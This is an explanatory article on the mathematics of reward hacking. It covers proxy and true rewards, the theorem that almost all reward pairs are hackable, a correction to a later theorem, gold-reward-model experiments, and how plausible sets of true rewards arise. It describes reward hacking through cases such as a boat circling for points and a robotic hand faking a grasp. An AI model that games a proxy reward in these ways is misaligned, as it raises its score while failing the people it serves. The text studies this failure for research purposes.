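# Defining reward hacking when there is no single true reward

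## What are a proxy reward and a true reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for them, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. Reward hacking is a failure of these systems in which the score rises while the result gets worse. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives this example alongside that of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

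Any such case involves two reward functions. The *proxy reward* is the one that training optimises, which for the boat is the game's points. The *true reward* is the one by which somebody judges the resulting behaviour, which for the boat is something like how well it raced. Hardly anyone would dispute the true reward in a racing game. For a robot that cleans a house shared by several people, or a chatbot open to the public, it is much less clear what the true reward is, or whether there is only one. The standard mathematics of reward hacking nonetheless starts from two fully specified functions, and most of it uses only a little linear algebra.

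### Return as an inner product

Formal work describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of *states* (the situations the program can be in), a finite set of *actions*, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of starting in each state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it may randomise. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. If the reward also depends on the next state, averaging over the possible next states gives a single number. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. The *return* of a policy, J, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns.

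The *visit counts* of a policy are the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state:

F(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

To compute the return, one can add up rewards step by step. One can also group the same terms by state and action, which gives

J = Σ_(s,a) R(s,a) · F(s,a)

This is the inner product of two vectors, the rewards R and the visit counts F. The environment and the policy affect it only through F, and R alone defines what counts as good.

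Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny environment. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The program starts in either state with probability one half, and γ is 0.5. One of their reward functions, call it A, gives 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. For contrast, let a second reward function B, which is not from the paper, give 2 for staying in either state and 0 for moving. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's specification.

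| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0→1 | Move 1→0 | Stay in 1 | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last row describes a program that always switches. If it starts in state 0, it moves from 0 to 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. If it starts in state 1, it makes that move at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a count of 2/3. The average is 1. By symmetry, the count for moving back is also 1, so the return under A is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The visit counts in every row add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ).

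Return is linear in the reward because it is an inner product. Doubling every reward therefore doubles every return, and averaging two reward functions averages their returns. For example, the average of A and B gives rewards of 1, 1.5, 1 and 1.5, and the four policies get returns of 2, 2.5, 3 and 2.5, halfway between the last two columns. "Always go to 1" has the highest of these returns, although it is not the best policy under A or B. So the best policy for an average of two rewards may not be the best for either one.

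### Policies as points in a polytope

The total visit count for a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the counts that lead into it, and no count can be negative. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and a bounded region defined by such conditions is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon with no dents. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that the visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, and that it is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' visit counts. They also prove that it lies in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof takes any policy that randomises and splits its visit counts into a weighted mix of a deterministic policy's counts and the counts of a policy that randomises over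 fewer actions. It repeats the split until only deterministic policies remain.

For the two-state example the dimension is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, so the whole set can be drawn in the plane. Let x be the count for moving from 0 to 1 and y the count for moving from 1 to 0. The count for staying in 0 is then 1 + y − 2x, and the count for staying in 1 is 1 + x − 2y. All four counts must be at least zero, so the policies fill a kite with corners at (0, 0), (0, ½), (½, 0) and (1, 1), which are the four policies in the table. Return under A is 1 + 4x, and return under B is 4 − 2x − 2y.

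The formula for A shows that a policy's return depends only on x, which is hard to see from the original table of rewards. A quite different reward function, with a reward of 4.5 for the move from 0 to 1 and 0.5 for everything else, also gives every policy a return of 1 + 4x. Two reward functions can therefore assign different rewards to every action and still give every policy the same return.

Every point inside the kite belongs to some policy. Skalse and colleagues recover that policy in their proofs by dividing the visit count for each action in a state by the total count for that state. At the point halfway between "always go to 0" and "stay put", the count for moving out of state 1 is 0.25 and the count for staying there is 0.5, so the policy leaves state 1 with probability one third. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give one half, which corresponds to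 a different point on the same edge. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway, where tossing a coin once to choose left or right for good is not the same as tossing it at every step. The geometry works only in the space of visit counts, because return is linear in visit counts but generally not in action probabilities.

In that space, a change of policy is an arrow from one point to another. If d is the new visit counts minus the old ones, the change in return is R · d, so its sign depends only on whether the arrow points with or against the reward vector. Going from "stay put" to "always switch" is the arrow (1, 1) on the sheet of paper, which adds 4 to the return under A and subtracts 4 under B. If A were the proxy and B the true reward, training that made this change would appear to succeed while lowering the true return. Two reward functions are a *hackable pair*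 if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The exact definition is given with the theorem about how common such pairs are.

A policy's position in the polytope determines which arrows are available. The policy that chooses at random in both states is at (½, ½), inside the kite, and a small step in any direction leads to another policy. "Stay put" is at a corner, where x and y can only grow. Return is a linear function on the polytope, so under any reward function it reaches its maximum at some corner, and at least one deterministic policy is optimal. For larger tasks the polytope can't be drawn (the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states), but the same statements hold.

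All this assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. A wish such as "clean the kitchen only if someone has cooked" fits the framework only when the state records the cooking.

### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues introduce a simpler example than the two-state environment. A household robot can clean three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its policy is a list with 1 for each room it cleans and 0 for each room it doesn't, so [1, 0, 1] means it cleans the attic and the kitchen. A reward function is a list of three non-negative values, one for each room. The return is the sum of the values of the cleaned rooms. With values [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 1 + 3 = 4.

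Formally, this is a task with one state, one step and eight actions, one for each set of rooms the robot could clean. The return is again an inner product, with the list of cleaned rooms replacing the visit counts. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of a cube. A robot that chooses at random is a point in the cube, and its coordinates are the probabilities that it cleans each room.

Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the robot is trained on a proxy reward that counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Under the proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0. Under the true reward, they score 1 and 2, so the ranking is reversed.

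The example has one owner, whose values are known. It could instead have two people in the house, one with values [1, 2, 3] and the other with values [3, 2, 1]. Both would value a clean attic and kitchen at 4, but the first would value a clean bedroom and kitchen at 5 and the second at 3. The set-up doesn't determine whose values are the true reward.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

For language models, the proxy is learned from people's choices rather than written by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied one such method to GPT-3. The developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its outputs and train a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer to predict which one the labellers would prefer. The scores are usually linked to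 choices by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−D/β)), where D is the first answer's score minus the second's and β sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and equal scores mean 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The developers then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, often with a limit on how far it may drift from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this step. Here the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, and the average score of the answers is a return in the sense defined above, linear in the probabilities of the answers.

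The reward model is therefore the proxy. The true reward would be whatever function the labellers' choices are supposed to reveal, and researchers have had to use a substitute for it.

### What has stood in for the true reward

Formal work mostly leaves the true reward as an unspecified function. In the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, it is one of two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and swapping them makes no difference. In one place the true reward is an owner's valuation of three rooms. In their discussion it is "broad human values", and the proxy is the reward for a narrow task, but the algebra is the same. Karwowski and colleagues treat the true reward as unknown. For their experiments, they sample two reward functions at random, take one as the true reward, and gradually blend the other into it to produce increasingly distant proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small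 artificial environments, the true return fell from an earlier peak as optimisation of the proxy continued. That figure depends on how they sampled the pairs, and it is not an estimate of how often a carefully designed proxy goes wrong.

Experiments on language models need numerical scores, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a workaround that later work has copied. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang and colleagues and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. As they optimised against each proxy, the gold score first rose and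 then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they study how the attainable gain in gold reward grows with the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and they use up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory relies on the other kind of stand-in, a hidden function. It assumes a gold reward that is "never observed" and treats each answer's value as an independent draw from a normal distribution. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

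Neither stand-in is a fact about what people want. The hidden function is a placeholder, so a theorem about it holds for any function substituted for it. That generality is the theorem's strength, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a person has such a function, let alone that a household shares one, and no way to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have criticised the assumption that rewards can encode human values at all.

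The gold model exists and can be queried, but it is a network trained on labellers' choices, so it is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. Their set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but leaves out the gap between the labels and what the labellers intended. Labellers may, for example, pick an option that only appears to match their intent, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues also warn that results might not carry over from the synthetic setting, for instance because reward models resemble one another. In their study, the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture. The design does measure well how far one learned score diverges from another when training optimizes the first. Using human judges instead of the gold model would have made most of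 these measurements too expensive to be practical.

Each stand-in also gives each behaviour a single score, even when the labels are noisy. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the gold model's choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Each of these differences counts as a random error around one underlying score, which is correct by construction for a synthetic annotator but may well be wrong for a human annotator who sincerely preferred the other answer.

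## When is a pair of reward functions hackable, and why is almost every pair hackable?

Skalse and colleagues compare policies two at a time. Take a set of policies Π and two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂. By their Definition 1, the two are *hackable* relative to Π and the environment if Π contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and *unhackable* otherwise. The definition covers every pair of policies in Π and makes no assumption about the route that training takes. Skalse and colleagues chose this breadth because reinforcement learning often settles on a policy far from the best one, and sometimes jumps to behaviour that nobody foresaw. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to turn cartwheels and outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

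Both inequalities are strict, so a policy change that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make a pair hackable. An unhackable proxy may therefore ignore differences that matter under the true reward, but it can't reverse them.

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. One reward function may be *trivial* on Π, meaning that every policy in Π has the same return, or the two may be *equivalent* on Π, meaning that they put the policies in the same order. A helpful proxy would be neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, but simpler than it and still safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues ask whether such proxies exist.

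Unhackability is symmetric because exchanging π and π′ exchanges the roles of the two rewards, so it doesn't matter which one is the proxy. It is not transitive, because a trivial reward is unhackable against every other reward, and transitivity would then make every pair of rewards unhackable.

### Eight ways to clean a house

The cleaning robot example shows that a small change to a reward function can make an unhackable pair hackable. Suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts the rooms the robot cleans, and consider two possible true rewards, one that values the kitchen at 2 and one that values it at 3.

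| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True reward [1, 1.5, 2] | True reward [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the kitchen at 2, any two rooms together are worth more than any one room, so a higher proxy return always comes with a higher true return and the pair is unhackable. With the kitchen at 3, a robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers its true return from 3 to 2.5. With this proxy, the pair is unhackable exactly when the most valuable room is worth no more than the other two together.

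Unlike the attic-only proxy described earlier, a proxy can leave out a room entirely and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show this for the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1]. They found no simple rule for which details a designer may safely drop. The only general test in this environment is to look for two sets of rooms that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

By the same arithmetic, [1, 1, 1] is unhackable against [1, 2, 3] and against [3, 2, 1], the values of the two people who shared the house in the earlier example. Yet those two rewards are hackable against each other, since a switch from the attic to the kitchen is a gain under one and a loss under the other. So the failure of transitivity isn't only a curiosity about trivial rewards. One proxy can be safe for two people who want opposite things, at least while the robot has only these eight policies. (What "hackable"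 should mean for several true rewards at once needs its own definition.)

The pair is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. If the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time, the proxy return rises from 1 to 1.5, while the true return under [1, 1.5, 2] falls from 2 to 1.75.

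### The geometric proof

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. In any environment, if the policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are equivalent on it. An open set here means some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. The set of all stochastic policies contains one: the policies that give every action a positive probability in every state.

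The proof needs only the fact that return is an inner product of rewards and visit counts. The visit counts of all policies lie in a flat space, so only the part of a reward vector that lies along that space can affect which of two policies has the higher return. Strip away the rest, and scale what remains of each reward to length 1. Call the results u₁ and u₂, and the angle between them θ. If a change of policy moves the visit counts by d, the two returns change in proportion to u₁ · d and u₂ · d. Now choose d = u₁ − u₂. This gives

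u₁ · d = 1 − cos θ and u₂ · d = cos θ − 1.

Unless θ is zero, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so a step in the direction d raises one return and lowers the other. (This choice of d is a shortcut. Skalse and colleagues instead compare the hyperplanes of equal return that pass through a single point, and show that two different hyperplanes always leave room for such a step.)

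The step d must also lead from one available policy to another. This is possible because some policy in the open set has room around it to move a little in every direction, and shrinking d changes the size of the two effects but not their signs. However, the set is open in terms of action probabilities, while d is a step in visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove a lemma that connects the two. A policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every state, and no other policy has the same visit counts. A standard result in topology then guarantees that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts.

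If θ is zero, one stripped reward vector is a positive multiple of the other. Then J₂ equals a positive constant times J₁ plus another constant, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The rewards are therefore equivalent, which completes the proof.

For a given non-trivial true reward, the only safe proxies are the trivial ones and those whose stripped vectors point in exactly the same direction as the true reward's. If the space of visit counts has at least two dimensions, a proxy drawn from any continuous distribution has probability zero of being safe, so almost every pair is hackable. The exception is a task with one state and two actions, where visit counts vary along a line and a stripped vector can point in only two directions.

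Even a nearly perfect proxy can be hackable. In the two-state environment, x is the count for moving from state 0 to state 1, y is the count for moving back, and reward A gives a return of 1 + 4x. A third reward function, C, gives 4 for moving from 0 to 1, 0.4 for moving back and nothing for staying, so its return is 4x + 0.4y. As a proxy for C, A leaves out only the small reward for moving back. Yet changing (x, y) from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.3) raises the return under A from 3 to 3.04 and lowers it under C from 2.2 to 2.16.

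A separate argument in the paper shows that the result depends on randomisation. It allows policies that depend on the past, so a policy can toss a coin once at the start and act on the outcome from then on. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable on this larger set. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise gives a family of mixtures whose returns rise steadily with λ. Any other policy π has the same return as one of these mixtures under R₁, at λ = α, and as one under R₂, at λ = β. If α and β differed, a mixture with λ between them would have a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the rewards are equivalent.

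The result also does not depend on return being linear in visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that train inside a learned simulation where the reward is correct but the predicted consequences of actions contain errors. Return is not linear in those predictions, so the earlier proof fails. The paper instead uses gradients, the directions in which a small change in action probabilities raises each return most steeply. If the two gradients are independent or opposed at any policy in an open set, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Otherwise, the gradients are aligned throughout the set, and the two returns rank all policies identically. Theorem 1 is a special case of this result.

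### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

Skalse and colleagues tested two ways of excluding policies that no competent training method would produce, and almost every pair of reward functions remains hackable under both (Corollary 2). One keeps only the policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the best. The other keeps only those that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. Pairs remain hackable because both sets still contain an open set. Mixing a tiny amount of random action into a deterministic policy gives a nearly deterministic policy whose close neighbours are also nearly deterministic, and doing the same to an optimal policy gives one whose close neighbours are all nearly optimal.

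In the two-state example, suppose A is the proxy and we keep only the policies whose return under A is within ε = 0.4 of its maximum of 5. These policies form a small triangle near the "always switch" corner, about 1.5% of the kite's area. Inside it, moving from (0.9, 0.85) to (0.95, 0.95) still raises the return under A from 4.6 to 4.8 and lowers the return under B, the reward for staying put, from 0.5 to 0.2. If ε were zero, all remaining policies would tie under the proxy and hacking among them would be impossible, but training would always have to find an exact optimum.

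Restrictions of this kind reduce how much return hacking can lose, even though the pair is still hackable. Within the triangle, the return under B can vary by only 0.6, compared with 4 over the whole kite. The smaller range helps little here, because every policy in the triangle is close to the worst possible under B.

### Finite sets, and a correction

The theorem does not apply to the robot's eight policies because a finite set contains no open region. Skalse and colleagues generalized this in their Theorem 2, which states that for any finite set of policies and any reward R₁, some non-trivial reward R₂ is unhackable against R₁ but not equivalent to it. Their original statement required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

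The proof gradually rotates the vector of R₁ to −R₁, where every strict ranking of policies is reversed. With finitely many policies, there is a first point along the way at which some strict inequality becomes a tie. The reward at that point is unhackable against R₁ because no ranking has reversed yet, but the tie means it is not equivalent to R₁.

C and A are an example of this. C assigns the four deterministic policies values of 0 for "stay put", 0.2 for "always go to 0", 2 for "always go to 1" and 4.4 for "always switch". Removing the small bonus for moving back makes the bottom two policies tie and leaves the order otherwise unchanged, which gives the same ranking as A. So A and C are unhackable over the deterministic policies, although they are hackable over all stochastic policies. On a finite policy set, a strict ranking also survives any sufficiently small error in the reward, and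 how small the error must be depends on the policies in the set.

The argument works only if the path from R₁ to −R₁ avoids trivial rewards, which are useless here because all policies tie under them. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that the original condition does not guarantee such a path. The visit counts also must not all lie on one line.

For example, "stay put" is at (0, 0), "always go to 0" is at (0, ½), and the policy that stays in state 0 and leaves state 1 with probability one third is at (0, ¼), halfway between them. Return is linear along this line, so for any reward it rises from one end to the other, falls, or stays flat. Two rewards whose returns change in the same direction are equivalent, two whose returns change in opposite directions are hackable, and a reward with flat return is trivial. No reward can give two of the three policies equal return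 and the third a different return, so the kind of proxy that Theorem 2 guarantees does not exist here.

The original proof miscounted the conditions on a trivial reward. It treated two different visit-count vectors as imposing two conditions, but a trivial reward only has to give the two policies the same return. So the reward must be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors, which is one linear condition. The rewards that meet it form a hyperplane that separates R₁ from −R₁, so every path between them crosses it. With three policies whose visit-count vectors are not on a line, there are at least two conditions, and a path can go around the trivial rewards.

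*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the oversight minor, which seems right for Theorem 2, since few large policy sets lie on a line. The same condition is missing from a corollary about *simplifications*, which are proxies that may add ties to the true reward's ranking of policies but never break existing ones. According to the corollary, any finite set of two or more policies with different returns allows a non-trivial simplification. This is false for exactly two policies, because the only tie available makes the proxy trivial.

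On an infinite set of policies that contains no open region, a pair of reward functions may be hackable or unhackable. Suppose three policies P, Q and S have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 2, 1 and 1. If the program may mix only Q and S, all the mixtures tie under the proxy and rank below P under both rewards, so the pair is unhackable. If it may instead mix P with Q and P with S, the pair is hackable. A mixture of half P and half S has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1.5, while a mixture of one fifth P and four fifths Q has a return of 1.2 under both rewards. Moving from the second mixture to the first is a hack because it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

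### What a two-policy guarantee buys

One might conclude from Theorem 2 that keeping the set of policies small avoids hacking. The smallest useful set contains a policy already in use and the newly trained one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proves a guarantee for this set.

Their method starts from a handwritten proxy. Training optimises the proxy, and an evaluator compares runs of the resulting policy with runs of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. Under certain assumptions, once the optimised policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. It follows that the repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to the set of those two policies. The new policy is optimal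 under the repaired proxy, so it scores at least as high as the reference there, and the theorem guarantees the same under the true reward.

With two policies, then, checking whether a pair of reward functions is unhackable takes one comparison, to confirm that they don't rank the policies in opposite orders. The robot's eight policies required 28 comparisons, and an open set requires infinitely many. Two points always lie on a line, so Theorem 2 does not apply to a two-policy set, and in any unhackable pair on it, the reward functions are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

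Still, the assumptions are demanding. The evaluator must make no mistakes and must judge each run by how much return it loses compared with the best possible policy. The evaluator must also compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and the repaired proxy must reproduce all of these judgements. In the experiments, which use simulated environments, the labels are noisy and depend on each run's return rather than on this loss.

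Moreover, a guarantee relative to a weak reference policy is weak. In one test environment, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, the reference policy waters only some of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also construct a small task in which their method, run without extra exploration, beats the reference policy but does not reach the best one. Further training produces a third policy, which the guarantee does not cover. When they continued to optimise the repaired proxies beyond the point used for the repairs, performance held or improved in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually deteriorated in a simulation of insulin dosing.

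### Hackable pairs that do no harm

Theorem 1 proves that a reversal exists somewhere in the policy set, but not how large it is or whether training would ever make it. A is hackable against both B and C, but fully optimising A leads the program to "always switch", which is the best policy under C and the worst under B. Any change that raises the return under A lowers the return under C by at most just under 0.3, about 7% of the distance between C's best and worst policies. Such a change can lower the return under B by the full 4. The robot with a kitchen worth 3 is similar to the case of C. A proxy that counts rooms is hackable, but a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house, which is also what the owner wants most.

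*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. Knowing that a pair is hackable does not settle whether optimising the proxy produces a beneficial or harmful policy, let alone a catastrophic one. Skalse and colleagues had already conceded much of this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and noting that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and observed hacking in five.

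Their main worry is that the definition is symmetric, so a pair counts as hackable even if training would never have found the policy with the higher true return. A robot that learns to wash dishes might have solved climate change instead, and a proxy that rewards only clean dishes ranks that behaviour too low, but nobody loses anything they would otherwise have had. But if a behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is simple, training may find it early. Proxy and true return then rise together for a while and people come to trust the proxy, but further optimisation lowers the true return.

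Skalse and colleagues suggest two changes to their definition. The first is to ignore reversals in which the true return changes by no more than some ε. With ε = 0.3, A and C would become unhackable, while A and B would remain hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adopts a similar threshold for errors in a simulated environment, requiring the gap in return to exceed ε in both the true and the learned environment. The second change is to weight each reversal by the probability that training encounters it. This would address the dishwashing case, but it requires a model of how optimisation moves through the policies, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

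These reservations bear on the paper's practical advice. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", and that developers should use them only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate it before deployment. They also infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable against broad human values. Hackability follows from Theorem 1 for any policy set with an open region, barring trivial and equivalent rewards. The conclusion about safety also assumes that training is likely to find a reversal large enough to matter, which neither the theorem nor its corollaries establish.

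## Where would a set of plausible true rewards come from?

The hidden function in the theorems and the gold model in the experiments each supply exactly one true reward. We could replace it with a *plausible set* of reward functions, which are either candidates for a single true reward or all count as true rewards. Someone then has to decide which functions belong in the set, and there are at least three different reasons for wanting such a set.

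The household robot might work in a house with one owner, who has definite values that nobody has measured completely. The true reward then exists but is *unknown*. In another house, two people have the values [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1], both perfectly known, so the true rewards are *plural*. In a third house, the owner hasn't decided whether the bedroom matters more than the kitchen, and there may be no fact yet about what she wants, so her values are *unsettled*.

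In all three houses the set is a list of reward vectors, so a theorem that uses only the vectors holds in every house. But the practical conclusions depend on where the set comes from. Suppose a change of policy lowers the return under one member of the set and raises it under the rest. If one member is the true reward and we don't know which, the change may be harmless, because the member it scores worse on may not be the true one. If the members are the values of two people, one of them loses. If the owner's values are unsettled, whether the change harms her may depend on what she comes to want, which the robot's behaviour could influence.

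The meaning of an average over the set depends on where the set comes from. If there is one unknown true reward, the weights can be probabilities, and the average return is a forecast of the true return. If the set contains the rewards of two people, the weights determine how much each person's wishes count, which no measurement can settle. If the owner's values are unsettled, the weights could be the owner's confidence in each view, but treating that confidence like betting odds requires a further argument. More answers from a single owner can shrink the set towards one function, whereas more answers from two people only give a more accurate description of their disagreement.

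*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) is an example of the plural case. It assumes two sources of preferences, each with its own hidden reward and its own Bradley–Terry noise. Training maximises one reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, while keeping the return under the other, which belongs to a protected group, above a fixed minimum. This setup suits two groups with different preferences better than two rival guesses about one person's wishes.

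### Partial identification

Most of the relevant theory concerns the case where the true reward is unknown. *Partial identification*, a term from econometrics, means that the available data fit several reward functions equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data from a given source. They model a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. A learner cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same data, so the best it can do is find the group that produces the same data as the true one.

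One such change, *potential shaping*, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. In the two-state environment, Φ(0) = −1 and Φ(1) = 1 turn reward A into the reward with values 4.5 and 0.5 that matched A on every policy.

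Another is *redistribution*, which applies when the reward depends on the state an action leads to. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 100 and −100 for those states give the same expected return as rewards of 0 and 0, because only the average affects it.

| Data source, with unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Can the remaining rewards rank policies differently? |
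|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A policy that takes better actions more often, by an exponential formula | Potential shaping, redistribution | No |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to the reward for impossible moves | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, changes to the reward for unreachable moves | No |
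| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Scaling, changes to the reward for impossible moves, and in some environments other changes that preserve the order and sign of the rewards | In some environments |

The last column follows from a result that Skalse and Abate (2024) recall in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Partial identification therefore often doesn't affect whether a proxy is hackable, because where the column has "No", all the remaining rewards are equivalent and a proxy is hackable against all of them or none.

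Under the Bradley–Terry formula, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. The formula makes a mistake less likely when the difference in reward between two options is larger, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Error-free choices reveal only the order. Noisy comparisons lose this advantage if people's mistakes don't follow the formula.

An optimal policy narrows down the reward much less. Suppose an observer sees the program in the two-state environment always switch. Rewards A and C both make this the best policy, although they are a hackable pair over all stochastic policies. So do a reward of 4 for moving from 0 to 1 and −1 for moving back, and a reward with those values reversed. The first of these gives "always go to 1" a return of 2 and "always go to 0" a return of −0.5, and the second swaps these returns. These differences don't affect a program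 that finds the exact optimum, but training often stops short of it, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies.

The table also assumes that the environment stays the same. If the odds of the action in the redistribution example shift to 60:40, the rewards of 0 and 0 still average 0, but 100 and −100 now average 20. According to Theorem 4.2 of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, this effect has no limit. When the data come from an expert's behaviour, a reward that fits them perfectly can take any average value whatsoever for every action whose consequences differ in the new environment. (The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state.)

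### Two comparisons and a wedge

With little data, the set is larger, and we can draw it. Suppose the owner's reward for an evening is w₁ × (number of clean rooms) + w₂ × (number of quiet hours), and she makes two comparisons.

- She prefers three rooms and one quiet hour to one room and two quiet hours. The difference is (2, −1), so 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.
- She prefers one room and three quiet hours to two rooms and one quiet hour. The difference is (−1, 2), so 2w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0.

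Together these give w₁/2 ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁, so a quiet hour is worth between half a room and two rooms. On a plot with w₁ and w₂ as axes, each answer limits the weights to one side of a line through the origin. The weights that fit both answers form a wedge of about 37 degrees, or a tenth of all directions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction with any number of features, and also treats demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops as comparisons.

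The weights (3, 2) and (2, 3) both lie in the wedge, but they give opposite rankings of two rooms with one quiet hour and one room with two quiet hours. If the owner also said which she preferred, her answer would cut the wedge in half. Some kinds of feedback narrow the region of plausible rewards more than others. In a small test environment with five pieces of feedback, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left the smallest region, because one demonstration implies many comparisons. With unlimited feedback, direct comparisons left the smallest region, because they can rank behaviours that no expert would demonstrate.

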